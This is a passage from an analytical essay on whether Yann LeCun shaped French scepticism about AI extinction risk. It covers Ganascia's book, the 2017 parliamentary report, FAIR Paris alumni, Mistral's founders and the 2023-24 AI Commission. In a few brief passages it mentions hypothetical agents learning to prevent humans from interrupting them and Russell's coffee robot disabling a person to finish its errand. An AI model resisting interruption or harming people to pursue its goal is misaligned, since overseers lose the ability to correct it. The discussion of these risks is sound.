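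LeCun won the debate under its rules, but his arguments only slightly reduced the majority that favored the other side. Because the audience had chosen to attend a debate about extinction, the vote is weak evidence of how persuasive the same arguments were elsewhere, and it is no evidence of whether they were sound.

### What he concedes, and how long he thinks it will take

LeCun concedes more than his interviews suggest. In the MIT slides, as in the Wired interview, he said that machines would eventually surpass human intelligence. He agreed that human-level AI carries risks, as every technology does, but maintained that people can mitigate all of them. He had already conceded in 2019 that designing good objectives is hard. But he has never conceded that these risks could lead to a catastrophe nobody intended, and he told Russell that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed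 as such".

LeCun's timescale has changed, although he has seldom given a number. In 2019 he saw no path towards autonomous machines with any real intelligence. In his 2022 paper he described designing and training world models as perhaps the main obstacle to real progress "over the next decades". At MIT in 2023, he estimated that human-level AI was "years to decades" away. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2024 that it would take at least a decade and probably much longer. That October, TechCrunch reported him as saying that getting everything in his programme to work would take years, "if not a decade".

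LeCun was not answering the same question in all of these remarks, and the last one concerns his own programme, about which any researcher is likely to be hopeful. The estimates do not fall steadily either, since the one on the podcast was longer than the one at MIT. But the outer limit he mentions has come down from decades to about ten years. He still differs sharply from those who expect human-level AI from LLMs within a few years, but he expects it much sooner than the general public would expect of a sceptic.

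In a 2019 reply to Russell, LeCun said that until there was "a hint of a beginning of a design" for autonomous AI, with some visible path towards it, they were arguing about the sex of angels. The phrase is a stock French expression for a pointless dispute, so a French colleague's use of it would be weak evidence of LeCun's influence. His objection was fair at the time, but in June 2022 he published a design that he called a path towards autonomous machine intelligence.

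## French scepticism about superintelligence before 2023

When LeCun published that design in 2022, well-known French scientists had been dismissing superintelligence for at least five years, mostly for reasons other than his. A superintelligence is a system far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. The French usually debated it under the name of the Singularity, the moment when machines would overtake people and progress would escape human control. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the mechanism in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at all such tasks could design a machine better than itself, which could then design a better one still. The American novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the name in a 1993 essay, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who later worked for Google, predicted that the Singularity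 would arrive in 2045.

### Ganascia and the myth of the Singularity

*Le mythe de la Singularité* (Ganascia, 2017) was the best-known French reply. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, who had studied engineering and philosophy, was a professor of computer science at the Université Pierre-et-Marie-Curie and chaired the ethics committee of the CNRS, the national research organisation. His research team worked on symbolic learning, an older branch of AI in which programs use explicit concepts and rules instead of adjusting millions of numerical parameters.

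Kurzweil bases his date on Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Ganascia answers that this is a past trend in one industry, not a law of nature, that miniaturisation has physical limits, and that faster chips do not amount to more intelligence. In his account, machine learning does not close that last gap, because a learning program gets better at a task using concepts and aims that people have given it. It does not invent new concepts, as scientists do when they replace a theory, or choose its own ends, which is what philosophers mean by autonomy. He concludes that the Singularity is plausible in the way a good story is, but that nobody has shown it to be probable.

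That is why he calls it a myth. He compares it to Gnosticism, an ancient religious movement whose followers thought the material world was badly made and hoped that knowledge would free the spirit from it. *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution reviewed by the preachers* (Ben-Ari, 2017) takes from the book a broader parallel with the monotheistic religions and their faith in a better world.

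Ganascia also asks who gains from the story. He compares the large technology companies to firefighters who start fires, since they build the machines, warn the public about them and then offer to keep everyone safe. He thinks the story also hides a real change, in which these companies, including the one LeCun worked for in 2017, take over work that used to belong to states. LeCun's 2023 accusation of regulatory capture sounds similar, but he accused companies of wanting the state to write rules that suit them, while Ganascia accuses them of wanting to take the state's place.

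Ganascia's point about Moore's law works well against Kurzweil but not against Good, whose reasoning does not depend on chips. His point about concepts does bear on Good's argument, because a program that can never go beyond the concepts it was given could hardly design a fundamentally better successor. But even if Ganascia is right about all this, he has not shown that capable machines are safe. Russell's coffee robot invents no concepts and chooses none of its ends, but the goal people gave it makes it dangerous, because it disables a human so that nobody can interrupt its errand.

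### The parliamentary report of March 2017

Ganascia was also one of the scientists Parliament consulted most. The Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques (OPECST) is a body of deputies and senators that advises both chambers on science. On 14 March 2017 its members unanimously adopted *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée*, a report by the deputy Claude de Ganay and the senator Dominique Gillot. De Ganay and Gillot (2017, p. 12) wrote that the imminence of a superintelligence "relève du fantasme" ("belongs to fantasy") and that in the long term the reality of the threat was "not certain".

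Their longer discussion, on pages 195 to 201, is less consistent. Under one heading they accept that the Singularity may be a long-term risk, and under the next they call it a dystopian prophecy that science cannot demonstrate. They say it makes no sense to deny that human-level AI is possible, and hardly more sense to predict when it will come. But on page 198 they object that human intelligence cannot be reduced to calculation and that the prophets forget emotion and the body. If that objection is sound, human-level AI is impossible, which contradicts their earlier statement.

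Here they draw on philosophers, above all John Searle and his Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rule book to answer written questions so well that the people outside believe they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker. Searle concludes that following rules is not understanding, so a computer can only simulate a mind. But the thought experiment assumes that the answers are good, so it sets no limit on what the room can produce. Someone can accept Searle's argument and be just as afraid of a system that plans better than people do.

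Later progress in AI has weakened two of their other arguments. They pointed out that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, could not talk or tell a cat from a dog. General-purpose models can now do both. They also wrote that a human and a machine together still beat any machine at chess and Go, which helped convince them that the future lay in partnership. The strongest programs now gain little from a human partner.

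On page 197, de Ganay and Gillot name Kurzweil as the main propagator of the idea of this existential risk, although he looks forward to the Singularity. They thus group the enthusiasts with the worriers, and most of their objections apply only to forecasts like Kurzweil's.

De Ganay and Gillot were far more concerned about losing control over AI systems, which they treated as a security problem. On pages 191 and 192 they describe a study by Ganascia and two specialists in cyberdefence and strategy, Thierry Berthier and Olivier Kempf. The three men were studying how a military crisis could arise from a chain of automated systems, each harmless by itself, with no will to do harm and no understanding of its own activity. De Ganay and Gillot also mention work at Google on learning agents that might learn to prevent people from interrupting them, and on a "red button" to switch such agents off.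 They wanted more research on this. When OPECST's president said at the adoption meeting that every machine must stay under human control, Gillot agreed and cited the red button.

The two rapporteurs took seriously, as an engineering problem, almost exactly the concern that Russell would raise with LeCun two years later. They never connected it with superintelligence, which they had called a fantasy.

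De Ganay and Gillot knew the other side's arguments. They met Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had made the worry respectable, and his colleague Stuart Armstrong, who told them human-level AI might come sooner than expected. In Paris they met Cédric Sauviat, an engineer and president of the Association française contre l'intelligence artificielle, which was registered in July 2015 and wanted a worldwide legal ban on AI research. De Ganay and Gillot found Sauviat's case well constructed but excessive, even unfounded (page 97), and believed that no other country had such an association.

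Ganascia appears four times on the rapporteurs' list of meetings. The roboticist Raja Chatila and Laurence Devillers, who studies emotion in spoken dialogue with machines, also appear several times. Facebook sent its European head of public affairs to a public hearing in January 2017, and one of its researchers, Antoine Bordes, took part in a conference at the National Assembly the following month. LeCun is not on the list for France, though the rapporteurs also travelled to the United States, where he worked.

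On page 200, the rapporteurs reproduce an article of July 2016 in which LeCun asked why anyone should expect a moment of rupture, since machines would simply become more intelligent and easier to use, and would amplify our own intelligence. He added that many disaster scenarios are written by people who do not know the field's limits. The rapporteurs' conclusion did not depend on his article, as they had given their verdict two pages earlier and had already cited Ganascia, Chatila, Devillers, Searle and others in support.

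LeCun may have done more to put AI on Parliament's agenda than to shape its views on extinction risk. The Senate's economic affairs committee asked for de Ganay and Gillot's study on 29 February 2016, 25 days after LeCun's inaugural lecture at the Collège de France. They count his chair there, along with AlphaGo's victory, among the events that made 2016 the year of AI.

### Villani's report and Luc Julia's book

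A second official report followed a year later. Prime Minister Édouard Philippe commissioned it from Cédric Villani, a deputy and Fields Medal-winning mathematician, who worked on it from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018. Villani presented the report, *Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle* ("Giving meaning to artificial intelligence"), to OPECST on 5 April 2018. It is organised around data, research, work, ecology, ethics and inclusion, and has no part devoted to superintelligence.

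Kyrou (2018), in *Les imaginaires de l’intelligence artificielle*, highlighted Villani's remark that AI research is inseparable from the fears and fantasies surrounding it, especially in literature and science-fiction films. The remark is gentler than the 2017 verdict. Villani treats the fears as part of the culture in which researchers work and leaves open whether any of them is justified.

The six members of Villani's mission were a research director at Inria, four staff of the Conseil national du numérique (the government's advisory council on digital matters) and an armaments engineer. None came from Facebook, which is a slight sign against LeCun's influence, but there is little evidence either way. Villani may have given superintelligence little space because others had persuaded him that it was fantasy, or because the government had asked him for an industrial and research strategy.

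Luc Julia, who had helped to create Siri, Apple's voice assistant, was a vice-president at Samsung when he published *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas* in January 2019. The book sold more than 10,000 copies in France. In the English version, *There Is No Such Thing as Artificial Intelligence*, Julia (2019) blames the fantasies about artificial intelligence on its name, which John McCarthy persuaded his colleagues to adopt at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. He thinks the subject had nothing to do with intelligence. He told ActuIA that he would rather speak of "augmented intelligence", and contrasted real AI with Hollywood's version.

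The name "artificial intelligence" misleads people, but renaming a technology does not change what it can do. Julia's forecasts are a better guide to his judgement. The headline of Colombain (2019), *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas et la voiture autonome n'existera jamais*, includes his forecast that the self-driving car would never exist. Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in several American cities, so the forecast can still be right only if it means a car that can drive itself anywhere.

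Julia and LeCun both reject alarm about AI, but LeCun expects machines to become more intelligent than people once someone finds the right architecture, while Julia denies that machines can be called intelligent at all. Julia's argument therefore gives no reason to fund research on world models.

### What LeCun said and signed

De Ganay and Gillot blamed much of the French public's anxiety on an open letter of January 2015, signed by 700 researchers and entrepreneurs, including LeCun. They found it striking that no serious argument supported the letter's warning about machines turning malevolent.

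Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, on 11 January 2015. LeCun is listed among the signatories as head of Facebook's AI laboratory, directly above Hinton and Bengio. Further down are Bostrom, Elon Musk and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to predict that AI would destroy humanity. The signatories asked for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not mention extinction, superintelligence or malevolence.

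LeCun could sign the letter in 2015 and mock the fear of extinction in 2016 without contradicting himself. His signature shows that the three future laureates could agree on a text about AI safety eight years before they publicly divided. It also means that the most famous French specialist had signed a letter that a parliamentary office unanimously dismissed two years later.

It is unclear whether he also signed the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which some 1,200 AI and robotics researchers endorsed after a conference in California. Signing them would be a larger concession. The signatories agreed that "catastrophic or existential risks" must be subject to planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact", and that systems able to improve themselves recursively need strict safety and control measures. Someone who thinks the probability of catastrophe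 is close to zero could accept the first clause, because it would then require almost no effort. Someone who calls recursive self-improvement a fantasy would find the second harder to accept.

LeCun's French statements of 2016 differ from those of 2023 mainly in their emphasis on who would benefit from AI. In the inaugural lecture, which de Ganay and Gillot quote on page 16, he said that AI, like any powerful technology, could serve all of humanity or a few people at the expense of the many. This is close to his later case for open models. Unlike Searle's admirers, he did not argue in the lecture, its accompanying essay or the July article that a machine cannot really think.

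### Whether French sceptics needed him

Almost all these publications date from 2016 to 2019, when the timing test is inconclusive, but the reasons in them are easier to date. Searle published the Chinese room in 1980. The passage that de Ganay and Gillot take from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who complained of half a century of broken promises about intelligent computers, dates from 2004. In *Le mythe de la singularité*, Ganascia returned to questions about minds and machines that he had raised in *L'Âme machine* ("The machine soul") in 1990, when LeCun was a young engineer at Bell Labs. The 1990 book shows that Ganascia was not new to the subject, though not that he already rejected the Singularity, which was not yet a famous idea.

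LeCun and Ganascia were also both reacting to the public warnings about AI that Stephen Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates made in 2014 and 2015. LeCun wrote his 2016 essay in reply to what he called the declarations of certain personalities. Because he and Ganascia were responding to the same people within a year or so of each other, they may not have influenced each other.

The French experts' wording also shows little sign of LeCun's influence. De Ganay and Gillot quote Ganascia, Chatila and Devillers at some length, and none of the three mentions the intelligence of a rat or argues that machines lack violent instincts because they did not evolve. Chatila instead says that a machine would need to perceive itself and grasp the meaning of its own actions. The idea closest to LeCun's is amplified or augmented intelligence, but the rapporteurs also credit it to a Google research director and to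 the French computer scientist Jean-Claude Heudin. The word "fantasme" is also weak evidence of his influence, since Devillers put it in the subtitle of her 2017 book and the publisher of Ganascia's *Intelligence artificielle* (2017) used it in the blurb.

National interest is a strong alternative explanation for the parliamentary rapporteurs' scepticism. The mathematician Stéphane Mallat told them that nearly all graduates of the specialised master's courses at the École normale supérieure were leaving France. De Ganay and Gillot feared that the country would drop out of the AI race. Their first proposal was to avoid placing too heavy a legal constraint on research, and their last was to be vigilant about alarmist portrayals of AI. These worries gave them reason to think that fear of AI would harm French laboratories, even without LeCun's influence.

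On this evidence, LeCun did not influence Ganascia's view, and de Ganay and Gillot would almost certainly have reached theirs without him. Julia's argument about a name is so unlike LeCun's that he probably did not influence it either.

Not everyone in France was sceptical. Sauviat's association was French, and in late 2016 Jacques Attali, a former adviser to President Mitterrand, called for a moratorium on AI technologies. A 2017 French-language article in a file published by Amnesty International in Belgium presented the books by Ganascia and Devillers as going against the prevailing alarm.

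Most of the older sceptics came from philosophy, robotics or symbolic AI, and deep learning had overtaken symbolic AI by 2017. When ChatGPT began to answer in fluent French at the end of 2022, it became harder to persuade the public that a machine was only shuffling symbols. Unlike the older sceptics, LeCun could explain the limits of such a system as one of the inventors of the technique behind it.

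## Researchers trained at FAIR Paris and what they say about risk

LeCun also had a laboratory in Paris where younger researchers learned that technique. More than 120 people have worked or written a thesis at FAIR Paris since 2015, and some later founded well-known French AI companies. If working near LeCun passed on his opinions, these people should be among the most likely to hold them. But we can't infer what someone thinks about extinction from a job at FAIR, so the evidence has to come from what they have said.

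### How the laboratory trained people

Facebook, which already had AI laboratories in California and New York, opened the Paris laboratory in June 2015 with six researchers and planned to more than double that number by the end of the year. The company's technology chief, Mike Schroepfer, said it chose Paris for the "concentration of talents" there, according to *Artificial intelligence*, an item on the French bioethics news site Gènéthique. The company also took the French research tax credit into account. The laboratory therefore recruited people whom French schools had selected and taught, and some of what they have in common may come from those schools.

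Facebook (2015) described an agreement with Inria under which doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers could study jointly. On its web page, one Inria team thanked Facebook for hardware received under a GPU partnership programme. In July 2018, Facebook (2018) reported that it had funded ten servers for French public institutions and raised the number of doctoral students at FAIR Paris from 15 to 40.

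These students had CIFRE contracts, a form of industrial doctorate that France created in 1981. A firm employs the student for three years and supervises the thesis jointly with a public laboratory. Meta's FAIR Paris invited applications in fields such as deep learning, computer vision and reinforcement learning. It also offered master's students internships of at least 12 weeks.

This arrangement limited how far LeCun's opinions could spread. He worked mainly in New York, so a student in Paris would usually have dealt with a FAIR researcher and a French academic. The theses were also on technical subjects, which students could research without discussing extinction. Timothée Lacroix, who later co-founded Mistral AI, wrote his on tensor factorisation for recommender systems, according to the speaker's biography published with his *Exploring the Latency/Throughput & Cost Space for LLM Inference*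 (2023). Tensor factorisation is a way of filling gaps in a table with several dimensions, for example to guess which film a user would enjoy at a given time of year.

Google, like FAIR, trained researchers in France. Its *Investing in France’s AI Ecosystem* describes a partnership with Inria, a sponsored chair at École Polytechnique, grants for doctoral and postdoctoral posts, and plans for CIFRE doctorates.

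*Career Paths of Former META FAIR Researchers* (2025), a study by the French economics consultancy Asterès, gives the most detailed figures. Meta paid for the study, though Asterès says it worked independently. Asterès identified 123 people who had been at FAIR Paris since it opened, of whom 59 had joined as researchers or engineers and 64 as doctoral students. Among the doctoral students, 42 had finished their theses and 22 were still working on them. The study's chart gives slightly different numbers.

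Asterès's count of 42 doctorates in a decade is probably too low. If FAIR had kept forty places filled on three-year contracts, it would have produced about 13 a year, and Asterès itself puts the average at around ten. The consultants identified people through LinkedIn and checked the list with current FAIR members, a method that could easily miss people who left early. This might also explain why they found that 50 of the 59 researchers and engineers were still at Meta, a very high share in a field where companies compete hard for staff.

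### Where its people went

In early 2025, 26 of the 42 people who had finished doctorates worked outside Meta, as did nine of the researchers and engineers. Asterès classified the employers of about 32 of these 35 people. Nine were at Mistral AI, six at Google DeepMind's Paris office, three in French public research and three at Kyutai. Others had gone to Apple, Microsoft, the defence company Helsing or the car maker Stellantis.

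De Ganay and Gillot had worried about graduates going abroad, but about 93 per cent of the people counted, excluding students still writing their theses, remained in France. About two-thirds of the people counted still worked for Meta, so France had kept them mainly because their American employer operated there.

Asterès did not ask anyone about risk, and its categories do not separate AI safety from other research. About 10 per cent of the leavers, or three people, worked in private non-profit research, which matches the three at Kyutai. So it seems that none of the leavers Asterès classified was then at a non-profit devoted to AI safety. Some may have been doing safety research at Google, in a start-up or at a university, which these figures would not show.

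Two of Mistral's three founders, Lacroix and Guillaume Lample, came from FAIR Paris, and so did its first employee, who started on 5 June 2023 according to Mistral AI. Fortune (2024) describes both founders as former Meta engineers. Lacroix joined FAIR in 2015, wrote his thesis with the École des Ponts between 2016 and 2019, and worked with Lample at Meta until 2023. His biography places him in New York, but he probably did most of the thesis in Paris, since the École des Ponts is just outside the city and Asterès counts him among the Paris alumni.

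The third founder, Arthur Mensch, is Mistral's chief executive. He came from DeepMind's Paris laboratory and never worked at FAIR. He testified about the founding under oath on 12 May 2026, before a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). He said the three men founded the company on 28 April 2023 with about fifteen people in France and England, most of them researchers. Their time at big American firms had convinced them that an oligopoly was forming, and they wanted to counter it. By the time of the hearing, Mistral had 1,000 employees, so its former FAIR staff were a tiny but influential minority.

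FAIR's alumni also helped start three smaller ventures. According to Asterès, three of Kyutai's six founders had been at FAIR Paris. A former manager of research engineers there co-founded Nabla, which makes software to reduce doctors' paperwork. A former doctoral student who had moved on to OpenAI co-founded WaveForms, a Californian voice technology company. Asterès cautions that it cannot establish a direct causal link between time at FAIR and the success of these ventures.

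These figures predate LeCun's departure from Meta and the creation of AMI Labs. In a 2026 interview at VivaTech, a Paris technology fair, LeCun said that the work on world models had begun inside FAIR, where it was already called AMI internally, as reported in French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. Because people who followed him to the new company chose to work on his alternative to LLMs, while those who joined Mistral chose to build LLMs, a survey of either company's staff on the future of LLMs would mostly reflect that choice.

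### Lample and Lacroix

At VivaTech, LeCun called people who expect larger LLMs to lead to superintelligence "LLM pilled". Lample appears to hold a very different view. According to Gizmodo, he said in May 2026 that the world would probably see superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine about as capable as people at most intellectual work, "very soon". His stated reason for caring was geopolitical, since he wanted Europe to have access to such models too.

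Lample's forecast that superintelligence will arrive very soon conflicts with one of LeCun's reasons for not fearing extinction, that engineers will have years of harmless failures to learn from. The forecast doesn't show whether Lample fears extinction, but if he doesn't, he needs a different reason. He may also have been promoting his company, as its investors and government customers are more likely to pay for European models if they believe superintelligence is close.

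Gerut (2026), writing in Fortune, quoted Lacroix as saying that Europe makes no equivalent of the advanced processors that AI needs. On The MAD Podcast's *Mistral AI vs. Silicon Valley* the same year, Lacroix argued that trust matters more than autonomy for AI agents. These remarks don't show whether he takes existential risk seriously.

One of the two FAIR-trained founders has spoken about superintelligence, but neither man takes a position on extinction in his remarks. Their past work at LeCun's laboratory and their company's dislike of strict rules are not enough reason to treat them as his allies. The same applies to the rest of the 123, because Asterès recorded where they worked but not what they thought.

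### Arthur Mensch, the contrast case

Mensch, the only co-founder who did not train at FAIR, has spoken about extreme risks far more directly than the others. In April 2024 he told the New York Times that, as a strong atheist, he did not believe in God and so did not believe in AGI. Fortune noted that he also wanted light regulation in Europe, which might explain some of his motivation. He still thought AI was important, and he expected workers to need retraining within about two years.

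The remark about God is a weak argument because it works only if AGI means something all-powerful or miraculous. The worry about AGI requires only a machine that plans and acts better than people do. Mensch usually makes a more modest comparison. École Polytechnique's *Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral, acting as a big brother* (2026) reports that he told students in January 2026 that AI is a bit like an electrician's work, and that his company's role is to turn megawatts into intelligence. He told the deputies in May that intelligence is ultimately like electricity.

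This helps explain why he is not afraid. People worry about power cuts and the price of electricity, but not that the current has aims of its own. The comparison fits a model that answers questions, but it fits much less well with the AI agents Mistral also sells, which take a series of actions on a customer's behalf.

Mensch also attacks the people who give the warnings. On 20 February 2026, at the AI summit in New Delhi, he told Le Monde and the radio station France Inter that extreme risks were "still science fiction" and that talk of them was mostly a distraction. He said the real near-term danger was massive influence over how people think and vote, and that the people who talked about extreme risks owned the tools for it. In May, when a deputy asked him about Anthropic's model Mythos, he replied that one American competitor was very good at "marketing de la peur" ("fear marketing").

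Mensch told the deputies that models had been improving at finding security flaws for six months, linearly, predictably and at every company at once. He added that Mistral's own models could discover all the flaws credited to Mythos. This is a fair answer to the claim that one company has a uniquely dangerous product, but it doesn't make the danger itself less worrying, because if every leading company's models can find such flaws, more people can use them to attack. Mensch used the point to argue for French control of the technology, since he thought it unthinkable to let Mythos scan the French army's code. LeCun was more relaxed at VivaTech, where he said that email had brought spam and scams and people had fixed those.

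Mensch does seem to fear dependence. When the economic affairs committee of the Sénat heard him on 22 May 2024, he said that Mistral existed so that the keys to the technology would not be left to the four companies that had captured most of the value of the past twenty years. French Tech Journal's *Spotlight Interview* translated extracts, in which he also said that Mistral let developers put the values they chose into its models. Two years later he told the Assemblée nationale that American companies were buying up Europe's electricity in a process he called "irrémédiable" ("beyond remedy"). He was therefore describing an irreversible loss of French control to American companies, rather than humanity losing control to machines.

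He also worries that people will stop thinking for themselves. The Bridge Chronicle's *Mistral AI CEO Sounds Alarm* reported his view that the greatest threat from AI is that people become lazy. He told the deputies that people reflect less as the machine does more, and that about ten designers at Mistral work on how to keep people alert when they make important decisions. Researchers who worry about existential risk could agree, because a person overseeing an AI system is a poor safeguard if they have stopped paying attention.

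Mensch's position became harder to keep consistent in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked laboratories to slow down. TecnoAndroid's *Mistral, Mensch respinge l’appello a rallentare di Amodei* gives Mensch's answer as "Don't pace" and attributes it to a European company's need to catch up. On 29 September he told CNBC that the American debate had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors".

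In the same interview, summarised in Constantin (2026), *A cover for the negligence*, Mensch conceded that agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect". Companies therefore need systems to contain them. A charge of negligence implies a real hazard that somebody failed to guard against, so it differs from a charge of science fiction or marketing. He could reconcile the two charges by saying that agents cause accidents but not extinction. He also has a commercial reason to concede exactly this much, because Mistral sells monitoring to its customers.

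### What LeCun passed on

Lample and Lacroix left Meta in 2023, and Mistral began on 28 April. By then the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause was a month old, but the extinction statement and the Munk Debate were still to come. If they absorbed LeCun's view of risk at work, it was mainly the version he had set out in 2016 and 2019, before ChatGPT. All the statements by Mistral's founders above date from 2024 or later, and there is no sign that any of the three changed his mind after an encounter with LeCun. The timing test is therefore inconclusive, as it usually is for this period.

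Mensch dismisses extreme risks without having trained at FAIR, so that training was not necessary for the view. He worked at DeepMind but does not share the opinion of its head, Demis Hassabis, who signed the extinction statement. Lample spent years at FAIR but does not share LeCun's doubts about how close superintelligence is. With so few people this is thin evidence, but it suggests that a researcher's view of risk does not simply follow that of the head of the laboratory.

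But Mensch is an imperfect contrast. His two co-founders came from FAIR, and he sat with LeCun on the AI Commission in 2023-24, so he may have heard LeCun's arguments directly or through his co-founders. Ifri's *AI and Systemic Risks* also announced a public dialogue, at a Paris institute for international relations, between Mensch and Hinton, who disagrees with LeCun about the risk and was by then a Nobel laureate.

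Mensch's wording suggests that LeCun was not his main source on extinction. His comparison of AGI with God is closer to Ganascia's treatment of the Singularity as a religious myth. LeCun also made a religious comparison, at VivaTech, but he likened people who want to block AI to the Catholic Church resisting the printing press. Mensch's complaint that extreme risks distract from present ones resembles the one Gebru and Human Rights Watch made in 2023. He does not use LeCun's more distinctive arguments, about evolved instincts and the limits of LLMs. The argument about LLMs would be hard for him to make, since he is raising money to train larger models.

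The two men are much closer on cultural power. At VivaTech, LeCun again argued for a diversity of AI assistants, adding that every model has a bias, as every newspaper does. Mensch told the deputies in May that models mediate information and action, and that without a European alternative France would import the biases of American and Chinese models. LeCun had been making this argument since at least 2023, so Mensch may well have taken it from him. But any French company selling an alternative to American models would also want to make this argument to Parliament.

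Commercial interest explains much of the rest of Mensch's position. Mistral gives some of its models away, which Mensch described to the deputies as a way to decentralise the market and displace the established players. He told them that regulation favours large companies, in technology more than elsewhere. LeCun makes a similar argument when he accuses the American laboratories of regulatory capture, but Mensch drew on his own company's experience. Mistral employs five people on compliance, and he said the same burden would frighten off a new entrepreneur. He could have reached this view by running Mistral, without LeCun's influence.

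Officials in Washington, who have no French company to protect, have also questioned the warnings. Constantin quotes David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, telling technology companies to stop pretending their motive for slowing down was purely altruistic. She also reports that Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, warned of a "coordinated campaign" of fearmongering. The suspicion is common enough outside France that no specifically French cause is needed to explain why people at Mistral share it.

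LeCun more likely passed on a habit of open publication. FAIR published its research, code and models, and its tools reached many people who had never met him. One of these tools, FAISS, a library for finding similar items in large collections, has attracted 180 outside contributors. LeCun also argued inside Meta for releasing the Llama 2 model openly, in what he says were weekly debates among the company's leaders. Lample and Lacroix worked for years in a laboratory that gave its results away, then started a company that did the same. But Mensch, who had not worked there, defends the practice just as firmly on commercial grounds. Open publication also spreads tools without spreading opinions, so a researcher can use FAISS every day and still be terrified of superintelligence.

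Schooling may also explain some of the resemblance. Mensch and Lample were both in the 2011 class at École Polytechnique, and Lacroix studied at the École normale supérieure before joining FAIR. All three attended elite French schools, but only two of them worked at FAIR. If French mathematicians and engineers of their generation already tended to distrust grand claims from Silicon Valley, FAIR would have hired people with that attitude rather than instilled it. Settling this would require statements from before they joined.

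Kyutai would be a better place than Mistral to look for LeCun's influence, because it is a non-profit laboratory, three of its founders came from FAIR Paris, and LeCun advises it. If one of those founders rejected existential risk by arguing that machines have no evolved instincts, LeCun's influence would be a more plausible explanation than it would be at Mistral, where commercial interest is a stronger alternative.

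LeCun may have influenced French opinion more through what his laboratory made possible than through what he told its staff. FAIR Paris employed Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, two of the three founders of Mistral AI. Mistral has since become France's national champion in open models, which gives the country a strong reason to resist heavy obligations on the firms that make them. This did not require LeCun to persuade Lample or Lacroix of anything. It is also not certain that they needed FAIR, because Google offered similar training in Paris, and the third founder, Arthur Mensch, came from there.

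## The French AI Commission of 2023-24

LeCun's laboratory could spread his opinions only informally, but from September 2023 he also advised the French government officially. Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne's government appointed him to the fifteen-member AI Commission, which it asked to "help put France at the forefront of the AI revolution". The commission started work on 19 September and gave President Macron its report, *IA : notre ambition pour la France*, on 13 March 2024. The official English translation is the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024). Three pages of the report discuss whether people should be afraid of AI and respond directly to the extinction statement of May 2023, which LeCun had not signed.

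### The members and how they worked

| Member | Position when appointed |
|---|---|
| Philippe Aghion (co-chair) | Economist, Collège de France |
| Anne Bouverot (co-chair) | Chair of the board, École normale supérieure |
| Gilles Babinet | Co-chair, Conseil national du numérique |
| Joëlle Barral | Research director, Google |
| Alexandra Bensamoun | Law professor, Université Paris-Saclay |
| Nozha Boujemaa | Executive for responsible AI, IKEA |
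| Bernard Charlès | Head of Dassault Systèmes, an industrial software company |
| Luc Julia | Chief scientist, Renault |
| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist, Meta |
| Arthur Mensch | Chief executive, Mistral AI |
| Cédric O | Former digital minister, adviser to Mistral AI |
| Isabelle Ryl | Director of the Paris AI institute PRAIRIE, Inria |
| Franca Salis-Madinier | Official of the CFDT trade union |
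| Martin Tisné | Head of a philanthropic programme on AI |
| Gaël Varoquaux | Research director, Inria |

The commission lists its members without their employers and explains that the government appointed them all in a personal capacity for their expertise. At least seven of the fifteen worked for a company or advised one. Google, Meta and Mistral, which build large AI models, each had an employee on the commission.

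The members met in 23 plenary sessions. Bouverot told a parliamentary hearing that they met every Friday at the Collège de France, where Aghion taught and LeCun had held his chair in 2016 (OPECST, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot*, *Compte rendu n° 188*, 2024). The members and their fifteen rapporteurs held some 600 hearings with experts and interested parties, and about 7,000 people answered a consultation on Agora, a government app.

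The commission held 600 hearings in under six months, or about 25 a week. That was far too many for all its members to attend, so the rapporteurs and small groups of members probably handled most of the hearings and perhaps most of the drafting. The members gave their "general approval" to the final text, which they described as a majority consensus, so LeCun, like any other member, may have disagreed with parts of it.

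### What the commission proposed

The members wanted the state to spend €5 billion a year on AI for five years, or 0.3 per cent of public spending. They proposed a €10 billion "France & AI" fund and a tax credit for companies that rent computing power in France to train models. Aghion told Parliament that €7 billion of the fund would be private money. The members also wanted easier access to health data, training for the whole population, and an "AI exception" that would free public researchers from administrative constraints and raise their pay.

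The commission justified the cost by predicting growth. If AI raised productivity as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, or as digital technology did in the United States around 2000, French output would be €250 to €420 billion a year higher after ten years. The commission expected this boost to growth to end once every company had adopted AI. But it thought AI might also speed up the discovery of new ideas, which would raise the growth rate permanently by an amount the commission could not calculate.

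At the international level, the commission recommended a World AI Organization to set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. It also proposed an international fund of €500 million a year for AI in the public interest, and a rule that anyone investing in computing power should offer 1 per cent of that power to developing countries. The proposed organization fits badly with LeCun's reputation as an opponent of regulation. He may have argued against it and lost, or accepted it because he thought it too remote a prospect to do harm.

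### "Should we be afraid of AI?"

The commission called its first chapter "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it" and divided it into twelve questions. The second is "Should we be afraid of AI?" On page 29, the commission answers "No", but adds that people must be vigilant, as with any tool. It then says that today's AI will not lead to the end of humanity. In the executive summary, it makes the same claim more sharply, adding "contrary to the horror scenarios put forward by some".

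The commission then reports the warning itself, a 2023 text signed by 60 specialists and famous people that made preventing human extinction a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't name the signatories or give their reasons. It complains that the most extreme risks often get the most attention, then cites an Ipsos survey for the insurer AXA in which 68 per cent of French respondents thought AI development should pause. The figures were higher in China and the United States.

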